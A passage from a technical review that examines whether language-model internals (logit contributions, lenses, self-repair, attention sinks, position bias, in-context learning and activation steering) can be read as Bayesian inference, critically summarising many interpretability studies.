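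### Token frequencies and temperature

A simpler prior would ignore even the current token and use only the overall frequency of each token, the unigram distribution. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for this prior in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. When the model was less certain, its predictions were closer to the token frequencies, just as a forecaster with little evidence should move towards its prior.

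To find neurons responsible for the pattern, Stolfo and colleagues took the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtracted the mean, which gave a direction in the space of logits. They then replaced each final-layer neuron's activity with its average, once normally and once while holding the logits fixed along that direction. For some neurons, holding the logits fixed removed much of the effect on the loss. They called these token-frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

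Adding *a* times the log frequency of each token to the logits multiplies the probabilities by the frequencies raised to the power *a*. Under Bayes' rule, a log prior enters the sum once, with a fixed weight of 1, but these neurons' activity varies with the context, so they change the weight of the token frequencies from one prediction to the next. Higher activity in one neuron moved the forecast closer to the token frequencies but, unexpectedly, it did this by lowering the logits of common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. This neuron corrects that excess instead of supplying the prior.

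They also studied entropy neurons, which make the temperature in the worked example more than a hypothetical. GPT-2 Small's unembedding nearly ignores about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, so they increase S and shrink all logits with little direct effect on any of them. In one experiment, the model processed 100 random passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Repetition makes the next token easy to predict. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its earlier average, the uncertainty of the predictions in the repeated half fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron had been holding the model's confidence down, which costs a little when the model is right and saves more when it is confidently wrong. (In Mohammadpour and Franke's small networks, the same division by LayerNorm strengthened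 a belief as evidence accumulated.)

The changing scale is also a problem for reading a head's contribution as a fixed addition to the logits. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared two measures of each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small. One held S fixed, as in the formula above. The other removed the head's output from the final stream and recalculated S. On average, the two measures differed by 49 per cent of the size of the actual effect.

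They then replaced S with a constant in one LayerNorm after another, fine-tuning the model as they went. In the resulting models, the two measures agreed exactly, and the formula for the logits no longer needed an approximation. The loss rose only slightly, by about 0.03 nats for GPT-2 XL on a filtered collection of texts. But the models became overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's forecasts fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and disabling its entropy neurons no longer had any effect. GPT-2 can therefore do most of its prediction with strictly additive logits, and it uses the changing scale partly to regulate its confidence.

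The size of a contribution is also an unreliable measure of its importance. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The same change to two very improbable tokens makes almost no difference. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Changes along the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least moved the logits less than random changes of equal length. But on average they changed the predictions several times as much, because the leading candidates differed strongly along those directions. A Bayesian account of a head should therefore measure the log-odds the head adds between plausible tokens rather than the length of the vector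 it writes.

### Predictions from intermediate layers

If each sublayer added evidence, stopping the sum early would give an intermediate posterior. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by applying the final LayerNorm and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer. Its weakness is that earlier layers may store information in directions that only later layers translate into logits. The tuned lens, from Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, therefore first applies a linear map and a shift,

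h̃ = A h + b

and trains A and b separately for each layer, so that the resulting forecast matches the model's final one as closely as possible.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied both lenses to a 12-layer model. The table gives the share of 204,800 tokens for which the most probable prediction was correct.

| Residual stream after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
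| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Applying the logit lens to the embedding gives the direct path with its own scale, and the resulting prediction is almost never right. After the word "Abraham", "Lincoln" became the leading prediction in the first layer, which fits the early bigram computation that Chang and Bergen found. In another example, "moon" overtook "planet" only in the eleventh layer.

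*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the tuned lens to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the leading predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33 per cent after the final layer. The later layers changed about 80 per cent of those early predictions. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing from overall frequencies and then refining the guess with context, which sounds much like a prior and an update.

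The lens itself could produce part of this pattern. If an early layer contained nothing that a linear map could use, the best lens would set A to zero and choose the shift b that gives the average of the model's final forecasts. That average is close to the overall token frequencies, so the lens would always predict a very common token. The "prior" would then be in b, which isn't part of the model. Gupta and colleagues varied the lens to check for such effects and concluded that their results reflect information in the early layers. But in Chang and Bergen's experiments, a linear map could produce good bigram predictions directly from the embeddings of two models, so a tuned lens may find a prediction that the model hasn't yet made. They regard the logit lens as too weak for early layers and the tuned lens as possibly too strong.

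One of Gupta and colleagues' experiments doesn't use lenses. They copied the residual stream from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into the same layer of a run on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied into an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied into a late one. The model could therefore recover the right set of options from the context if enough layers remained after the copy. The switch happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed the valid options as the leading candidates. This is good evidence that models narrow down the candidates before choosing among them, but it doesn't test the early frequency guess.

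In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained similar lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The model's eventual choice was the leading candidate at about 20 per cent of positions in the first layers, and at 35 per cent after roughly a fifth of the depth. In the middle part of the network, which took up 59 per cent of the layers on average, updates increasingly favoured some candidates over others. Deeper models mostly had a longer middle part. Accumulating evidence could produce this pattern, but Lombardo and colleagues describe the middle updates as overriding earlier content, which is different from adding independent evidence to it.

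### Compensation for a missing component

With independent evidence, taking away one piece leaves the others unchanged. If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit, removing the head should lower the logit by 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this for each head in Pythia-1B by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text, across a million tokens of training text. For many heads, the logit of the correct token fell by less than the head had contributed. If it falls by only 0.2 when the head contributed 0.5, they call the missing 0.3 self-repair.

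Some of the repair requires no response from later components. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by less. If S and S′ are the scales before and after, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution, then with all other components frozen

Δℓ = (S/S′ − 1)ℓ + (S/S′)ΔDE

If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost contribution is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

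Other repairs come from later components whose outputs depend on what is already in the stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate, even in models never trained with missing parts, and that late feed-forward sublayers lower the logit of the most probable token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces one such case. For a sentence like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", three heads copy "Evelyn" to the output, while two others lower that name's logit. When the copying heads are missing, these two lower it less, which explains 39 per cent of the self-repair. Further heads take over some of the copying by a different mechanism.

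These results contradict the idea that every component adds independent evidence, but they are compatible with the more general formula, in which the likelihood of e₂ depends on e₁. A component that calculates only what the stream still lacks should contribute more when an earlier source is missing. Suppressing a prediction that several heads have already made could likewise remove evidence counted twice. Rushing and Nanda discuss a related idea, that each layer improves the prediction step by step, but call it speculative. In their measurements, the amount of repair varied widely between tokens, and the correct logit sometimes rose after they removed a helpful head. A Bayesian account would have to predict how much repair occurs, for instance by predicting that suppression is strongest when several heads have copied the same word.

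### Additive but not linear

Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", but John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The stream is a linear function of the sublayer outputs only in the trivial sense that it is their sum. It is not linear in the input tokens or in the earlier layers, because attention weights, feed-forward sublayers and LayerNorm are all non-linear. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, every later sublayer receives a different input and may change its output, so the final stream doesn't simply change by v.

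Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same trivial sense. Its last state is also a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the last layer and 0 for the others. So the form of the architecture can't justify the logit lens, whose predictions would be guaranteed to be valid only if the later layers were linear. Hewitt accepts that the logits are linear in the final state after normalisation, and that adding vectors to the residual stream often works in practice. Researchers should judge such methods by their results.

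Defenders of the Bayesian reading can concede most of this, because Bayes' rule adds log-likelihoods, and a log-likelihood can be any function of the evidence, however non-linear. The logit formula likewise only requires the contributions to be summed at the end, and with S fixed that sum is exact for each input. Hewitt's comparison also leaves out that, without residual connections, the sum has only one non-zero term, so it can't separate the current token's contribution from those of the context. Residual connections make that separation possible, which matters for the Bayesian reading, but they don't guarantee that the parts are a prior and a likelihood.

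The objection does count against a stronger claim, that the prior can change while the evidence stays the same. In Bayes' rule, P(e | w, t) doesn't depend on the value of P(w | t), but changing the embedding in a transformer also changes the queries, keys and values of every later layer. An experimenter could avoid this by editing the direct path's contribution only at the final LayerNorm, with all other outputs frozen. But the logits would then change by the edited amount in any transformer, apart from the effect of S, so the result would not be evidence for or against Bayesian inference. A more informative test would be to take a word that one head attends to, estimate from a large body of text the factor by which that word changes the odds between two plausible next tokens, and compare the logarithm of that factor with what the head adds.

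## Attention patterns and uncertainty in large language models

An experimenter has to know which word a head used before comparing the head's contribution with the evidence in that word. Under the soft-retrieval reading, the attention weights indicate which word this is, but in a large model a word can have a large weight and hardly affect the output.

### Attention weight and influence

If two tokens have identical value vectors, attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on them give the same output as weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The weights on 1,000 tokens can vary in 999 independent ways, but a head of dimension 64 outputs only 64 numbers, so at least 935 of those ways leave the output unchanged. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) reviews the proof that infinitely many attention distributions can give the same prediction when the input is longer than the head dimension. *On Identifiability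 in Transformers* (2019) splits the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, and most of the attention to separator tokens falls in the second part. Later layers receive only the weighted average of the values, so they can't recover a head's "posterior" over sources from its output.

In 2019 researchers began to debate whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found very different attention distributions that gave identical predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts Serrano and Smith's finding that removing highly weighted tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes had a large effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM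 Prompting* (2025) relies on this reply when it uses attention to show which sentences of a legal case matter. Most of the early studies used classifiers rather than models that generate text.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, measured how much each word of a prompt influences the answer in four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced one word at a time, recorded how much the answer's score changed, and tried to predict these changes from the attention weights of a single run. Their method treats the network as an electrical circuit. Moving to another position through an attention weight α has a resistance of 2/α, so a weight of 0.5 gives a resistance of 4 and a weight of 0.01 gives 200. Staying at the same position has a resistance between 1 and 2 per layer. The method scores each word by the inverse of the resistance along the single route to the answer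 that has the least resistance.

These scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. The effects measured with two random replacements of the same word correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so noise left limited room for improvement. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the weights along each route and adds up all the routes, did much worse and mostly ranked words by position. In a 28-layer model, the previous token has 28 routes to the answer, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷.

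Attention weights carry information about influence if one follows the strongest route. In at least 94 per cent of prompts, the strongest route from the word containing the answer reached the final position in a single jump, as expected of a lookup. But all the tasks required the model to find an answer in the prompt, so they favoured lookups.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added up to 2 to the attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) in every head. In the probabilistic reading, this multiplies the prior odds of these tokens against all others by up to e², or about 7.4. Average attention to them rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and seemed to get worse in one with 3 billion.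 Function tokens may have been the wrong tokens to boost. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but looked for better predictions at distances of 40 to 90. Their result shows that more attention to a token doesn't necessarily make a model use it better, but it hardly tests whether attention weights represent beliefs about relevance.

### Attention sinks

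In many language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. Sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so they can't be a source of useful information in the ordinary sense.

A sink usually has a small value vector. Let β be its weight, v_s its value and v̄ the average value of the other tokens, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The head's output is

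βv_s + (1 − β)v̄

If the sink's value vector v_s is close to zero and its attention weight β is 0.9, the output is about a tenth of v̄, the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The sink then works like the hypothesis "none of these tokens is relevant", and the larger its weight, the less of the retrieved information reaches the residual stream.

Xiao and colleagues explained sinks as a result of softmax, according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The weights must sum to one even if no token matches the query, and every later position can reach the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, similarly describes softmax as having no natural "null" option. Litman and Guo turn this into an account based on priors. With uninformative content scores, a uniform prior leaves the weight spread over irrelevant tokens. If the sink's score exceeds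 every other score by at least δ, the total weight on the other L − 1 tokens is at most

(L − 1) / (e^δ + L − 1)

With 1,000 tokens, a margin of 9.2 in favour of one token limits the total weight on the others to about 9 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent under a uniform prior. A 125-million-parameter model given a trainable prior learned a sharp peak at the first position.

Litman and Guo say that a standard transformer has to create this margin with an unusually long key. But *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that sink tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat had much shorter keys and shorter values than other tokens. A short key can still get the highest attention score if most queries point towards it and away from the other keys. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this happens because a few early feed-forward sublayers give certain tokens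 enormous activations, and normalisation turns the resulting vectors into nearly the same vector whatever the token. Their keys are therefore almost constant across prompts, and some heads learn queries that match them. This fits the timing in Llama-2-7B, where *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the first token's vector grew sharply around layer 2, just as the sink appeared.

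Long and colleagues attribute sinks to the lack of a reliability signal. They argue that if a layer always adds the whole attention output, it can leave a good estimate unchanged only by putting its weight on a small value vector. But larger values could also cancel each other out, so a sink isn't strictly necessary. An ordinary head can also already vary its effective gain through 1 − β, as the formula for the sink's output shows. Their measure of precision is poorly suited to testing whether β rises when the evidence is less reliable. A head of dimension 64 that puts all its weight on one token gets a precision of 128, even if that token is a sink, because it has no differing values to combine. In the gated model they examined, heads with more attention on the first token had somewhat higher calculated gains (a correlation of 0.25).

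In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) emphasise that sinks numerically rescale the contributions of the other tokens. They limited the size of residual-stream activations while training models with 2 billion parameters. Training diverged with a limit of 100 or lower, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. When they added a gate that could rescale each attention output directly, training remained stable even with a limit of 10. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a learned extra term in the softmax denominator, which in effect gives each head a null option, and their real tokens do not act as sinks.

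These accounts are mostly compatible. When a head has nothing useful to retrieve, its output should be small, and attending to a sink keeps it small. All three accounts predict that a gate or a built-in null option will reduce sinks, so that result can't be used to distinguish them. The reliability account would gain support if the sink's weight rose when a source was made less trustworthy but no less relevant.

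*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that some sinks in image models have ordinary-sized values and broadcast the same information to many positions. Setting the value of a "do nothing" sink to zero hardly changed the model's representations, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed them. The paper did not test language models. Position doesn't fully explain sinks, since some language models develop additional ones in their middle layers, including at tokens more than a thousand positions into the text.

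### Position bias

Language models often use information in the middle of a long prompt less accurately than information at the start or end, a problem known as "lost in the middle". If a model learned its prior over positions from text, that prior should reflect where useful information tends to be. A preference for the start and end could also come from the architecture.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, make the architectural case with a version of attention rollout. For each layer they define

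R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where A contains the attention weights, averaged over heads and texts. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, and λ is the size of the attention output divided by the combined sizes of that output and the residual stream. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives each input position's total influence on the last position.

Three tokens and two layers are enough to show the effect. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The influences of the three positions on the last one are then

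| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| With residual connections (λ = 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The causal mask favours the first token because every position can draw on it, both directly and through other tokens. The residual connection favours the last token because it keeps part of that token's representation in place. Together they produce a U-shaped pattern of influence across positions. Xinyi Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that in an infinitely deep network, attention alone collapses all influence onto the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that residual connections prevent this collapse only if the λ values of all layers have a finite sum. A constant λ of 0.1 would still lead to collapse, but more slowly. Any real model has finitely many layers and therefore a finite sum, so the theorem can't be used to judge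 how close a given model is to collapse.

The finite-depth calculation is easier to test. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared it with gradients averaged over 1,000 texts. These gradients measure how strongly a small change in each input embedding affects the prediction. A distance of zero in the table means two influence profiles are identical.

| Calculation | BLOOM-176B, rank correlation | BLOOM-176B, distance | MPT-7B, rank correlation | MPT-7B, distance |
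|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −0.57 | 0.65 | −0.43 | 0.62 |
| With residual connections | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Also with average content scores | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Residual connections clearly improve the fit. The calculation uses ALiBi's position bias and λ values measured in the trained models, but no information about where useful words occur. The U-shape is therefore a prior only in the sense of a default rather than a belief learned from text. Both models use ALiBi, while most current models use RoPE, which this part of the theory doesn't cover.

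Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, explain how a decoder can favor recent tokens without any position encoding. In a simplified case, the input vectors are independent and equally long, and the first layer replaces each one with the plain average of all vectors up to and including its position. The average at position 9 then shares four input vectors with the average at position 4, but only one with the average at position 1. Averaging more vectors gives a shorter result, which exactly cancels position 4's advantage in the dot product. LayerNorm gives all the averages the same length, so the score depends on their cosine similarity, which is √(4/9), or 0.67, for position 4 and √(1/9), or 0.33, for position 1.

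In simulations with 16-dimensional vectors that shared a common component, the nearer of two earlier tokens had the higher second-layer score 63.8 per cent of the time. Adding residual connections lowered this to 59.3 per cent. With 64 dimensions, the figures were 55.4 per cent without residual connections and 54.6 per cent with them. The simulated networks had no learned weights, so the effect may be small compared with what training adds.

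Herasimchyk and colleagues find that residual connections strengthen recency, and Kim and colleagues find that they weaken it. Both findings can be true because the two papers measure different things. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure total influence across all layers, including what the last token keeps of itself, while Kim and colleagues measure attention scores between different tokens. A residual connection can make those scores more even and still preserve more of the last token.

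Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory plausibly explains why models neglect the middle of a prompt, although neither study tested task performance. Neither study explains "context rot", the fall in performance that Hong and colleagues found in 18 models as inputs grew longer, which began well before inputs reached the models' stated limits. Average attention is not a reliable guide to such failures. In the models that Dangal and Shakya examined, it was 82 to 92 per cent lower at 80 tokens than at 5, but the rate of decline did not predict which models could retrieve a fact.

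Content can also override the default position bias. Jin and colleagues found that, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens, the effect of replacing a word hardly depended on its position. Their prompts contained a word that mattered to the prediction, whereas a gradient averaged over ordinary text mostly measures words that matter little. A prior should behave roughly this way when the evidence is strong, but large enough content scores would outweigh any additive position bias, whether or not it acts as a prior.

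### Value vectors and predictive uncertainty

In the small-model tasks, value vectors lay along a curve ordered by forecast uncertainty. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for this pattern in released language models, including Pythia, Phi-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. They selected 75 prompts from Wikipedia, news, fiction, code and general-knowledge questions to cover a range of predictive uncertainty, and made further sets from single subjects such as mathematics. For each prompt, they took the last token's value vectors from every head in the final layer and found the directions along which these varied most.

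The table gives the share of variance in the first two directions, how much the entropy of the attention weights falls from the first layer to the last, and the error on the labelling task described below.

| Model | Variance, mixed prompts | Variance, mathematics | Fall in attention entropy | Labelling error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86% | 0.31 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 82% | 0.44 |
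| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% | 65% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 20.4% | 50.2% | 51% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 31% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.8% | 53.3% | 24% | – |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% | 5% | 0.59 |

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the greater concentration on mathematics prompts as the model using one mode of inference instead of several. If so, the main direction should also track uncertainty better on these prompts, but it tracked it less well in all three models with reported correlations. The size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.14 in Pythia-410M, from 0.34 to 0.16 in Phi-2 and from 0.59 to 0.51 in Llama. Mathematics prompts also have a narrower vocabulary, which by itself would make the vectors more alike, as the researchers acknowledge. (Some of the variance figures conflict within the paper. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the first direction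 has 79.6 per cent of the variance in one place and 12 to 25 per cent in another.)

Value vectors in the final layer can be expected to correlate somewhat with uncertainty anyway, because they are a linear function of the normalised residual stream, which already contains most of the information that determines the prediction.

An attention sink would also produce the fall in attention entropy that is taken as evidence that hypotheses are eliminated layer by layer. For example, if a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 99 others, its entropy is 91 per cent lower than that of uniform attention, even though it has found nothing relevant. The measure includes the first token, so a fall of 86 per cent could reflect the elimination of hypotheses, heads becoming inactive, or both.

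DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses keys and values through a shared vector of 512 numbers, shows a fall of only 5 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the small fall to this compression because DeepSeek-LLM-7B, an older DeepSeek model without it, shows a fall of 51 per cent. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite also uses a mixture of experts, which they consider a cause of weak narrowing in the Mistral family.

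The paper also reports that trained models have unusually orthogonal keys, which would give each hypothesis its own direction, but its measurements show that the keys are less orthogonal than random vectors. The average absolute cosine between columns of each key matrix, which is zero when the columns are exactly at right angles, was 0.034 to 0.18 in most layers. The paper gives a baseline of 0.02 to 0.04 for random vectors of the same length, but its formula, √(2/πd), gives 0.012 to 0.025 for the stated dimensions of 1,024 to 4,096. The measured cosines are two to three times the random value in Phi-2 and about nine to ten times in Llama-3.2-1B.

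The paper's claim of a two- to tenfold improvement depends on other baselines. One is 0.11, the value for vectors with 64 components, but the columns have at least 1,024. Another is 0.35 to 0.45, which the paper attributes to untrained models. Independent random weights would give about 0.025 for Pythia-410M, so the 0.35 to 0.45 range needs an explanation before it can support the claim.

### A labelling task and an intervention

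To test whether models update on evidence in a prompt, Agarwal and colleagues gave them zero to eight examples such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. The exact Bayesian answer comes from a model in which an unknown proportion θ of words is positive, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, and each label is correct with probability 0.9. The probability that a label is "positive" is therefore 0.1 + 0.8θ.

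In every model except DeepSeek-V2-Lite, forecasts became more certain as the number of examples grew. The position of these models' value vectors along the main direction correlated with the exact entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The size of the errors is harder to interpret, because the paper defines the exact entropy as that of the posterior over θ but compares it with the entropy of a forecast. If we instead use the entropy of the next label, the exact value starts at 1 bit. Eight "positive" labels in a row raise the probability of another to 0.81 and lower the entropy only to 0.70 bits. A model that always gave both labels equal probability would then never be wrong by more than 0.30 bits, but four of the five models had larger average errors.

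A control condition raises another problem. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, the value vectors largely stopped moving along the main direction. They count this as a success because, they argue, shuffled labels provide no evidence. But the posterior in their Bayesian model depends only on how many times each label appears, so shuffling doesn't change it. The language models evidently responded to whether the labels fitted the words, which is sensible for models that encode the meaning of "happy", but the task was meant to measure a different update.

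Agarwal and colleagues then removed the main direction from the value vectors of Pythia-410M. Removing it at one layer reduced the correlation between the vectors' position along this direction and the model's uncertainty from about 0.3 to nearly zero, which was inevitable because the vectors no longer had a component along that direction. Removing it at five layers at once had little effect on the forecasts, changing the error on the labelling task and the correlation with the exact answer by less than 1 per cent. Removing random directions instead slightly improved both.

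They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but isn't where it happens. The result rules out a strong dependence on these five directions for this task in this model. The model could still have a usable representation of its uncertainty, because later layers may not use the direction of greatest variance. Similarly, ordinary regression on Mess3 found directions that encoded the belief but had almost no effect on the forecast. A better test would be to search for directions that change the forecast when edited, as the successful search on Mess3 did.

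## Whether language models update on context as Bayes' rule requires

Labelling words from a few examples is a case of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. If the model does this by Bayesian inference, its predictions should change in specific ways as it sees more examples. Researchers can test this from the outputs alone, without knowing which heads or directions to examine.

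### In-context learning as inference over concepts

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual Bayesian account. Its example is a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a hidden concept θ, such as the format of a short biography. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. Its forecast is then the posterior predictive that cross-entropy training rewards, with θ standing for a task.

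Prompts differ from training documents, though. A biography would hardly ever go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still becomes the most probable if each example adds more evidence for it than this mismatch can remove. Suppose an example favours the right concept by 2 nats on average and the mismatch removes at most 0.5. After ten examples, the odds of the right concept over a wrong one have grown by a factor of at least e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. Longer examples help because every token can add evidence, while the mismatch occurs only where one example meets the next.

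The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, and that the mixture includes the prompt's concept. The proof also covers only which answer is most probable, not the probabilities themselves. In experiments on synthetic documents drawn from such a mixture, both transformers and LSTMs learned in context. Larger models learned in context better even at the same training loss, which a theory about the training distribution alone can't explain.

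### What Bayesian updating predicts

Take a coin with an unknown probability of heads, and a prior equivalent to having already seen u heads and t tails. After h heads in n flips, the forecast for another head is

(u + h) / (u + t + n)

With u = 8 and t = 2, the forecast starts at 0.8. After 100 flips with 50 heads, it is 58/110, or 0.53, because the prior has less influence as evidence accumulates. The forecast depends only on the number of heads and tails, not their order. With two hypotheses, each independent observation adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds, as in the contract example.

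The forecast also shouldn't drift on average. With u = t = 1 and one head so far, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2, so the expected new forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A forecast can be wrong because of the prior, the update or both, and we can't tell which from a single forecast. Log-odds of 2 after four examples could come from a prior of 0 with each example adding 0.5, or from a prior of −2 with each example adding 1. Varying the number of examples distinguishes the two cases. Enough evidence normally overcomes a wrong prior, but a wrong update can add a new error with every example.

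### Steering as a change of prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) estimated both quantities in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main task used up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. The yes-or-no answers in the prompt all fit one persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question as the persona would. In another task, they swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the model had to work out the new meanings from labelled financial sentences.

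They combined the examples with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity. To find the vector, they averaged one layer's activity over prompts that fit the persona and over prompts that don't, and took the difference. If o is the odds that the model gives the persona's answer, their equation is

log o = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N the number of examples and b the prior log-odds without steering. The constants a, b, γ and α come from fitting the equation to the model's behaviour. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the odds become even after 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers this to 9 examples, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

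The term am rests on the assumption that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the model's activity. Adding m times a fixed vector then shifts the log-odds by a fixed multiple of m, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues call this a change of prior because it doesn't depend on the examples. But Bayes' rule adds prior and evidence in the same way, so the shift could equally be a fixed piece of extra evidence. Both readings make the testable prediction that steering moves the whole curve without changing what each example contributes.

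For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions at steering strengths not used in the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities across five personas. The predicted and observed numbers of examples needed to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97. The relation no longer held at large steering strengths, and steering typically worked in only one or a few layers. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

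The exponent 1 − α departs from simple Bayesian updating. Every example in the prompt fits the persona. If the examples are independent and there are only two fixed hypotheses, each example should add the same amount to the log-odds on average, so the log-odds should grow in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues derive this linear growth, then add the exponent because earlier studies had found slower growth. With α = 0.5, 100 examples count as 10, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth as much as the first.

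Slower growth can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose the persona always gives matching answers, and the alternative is a speaker who does so with an unknown probability, all values from 0 to 1 being equally likely. The probability that this speaker gives N matching answers in a row is 1/(N + 1), so the evidence for the persona is log(N + 1). After 100 examples that is 4.6, compared with 69 if the alternative were a speaker who answers at random. An ideal reasoner who allowed for many kinds of speaker would therefore also learn less from each further example. We can't tell from the fitted α whether a model is reasoning this way or discounting evidence it should count in full.

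The equation also fits averages over many prompts better than individual results, as Bigelow and colleagues point out. An average probability of 0.5 could come from 0.5 on every prompt, or from nearly 1 on half of them and nearly 0 on the rest. The omitted data differed from the rest only in steering strength, so the test was mostly of interpolation. Formulas without a Bayesian interpretation may fit just as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a formula for how accuracy grows with the number of examples. In GPT-2 models, this formula was about as accurate as existing ones, although its terms are easier to interpret. The persona results are good evidence that steering and examples have additive effects on the log-odds, but weaker evidence that these effects are a prior and a likelihood.

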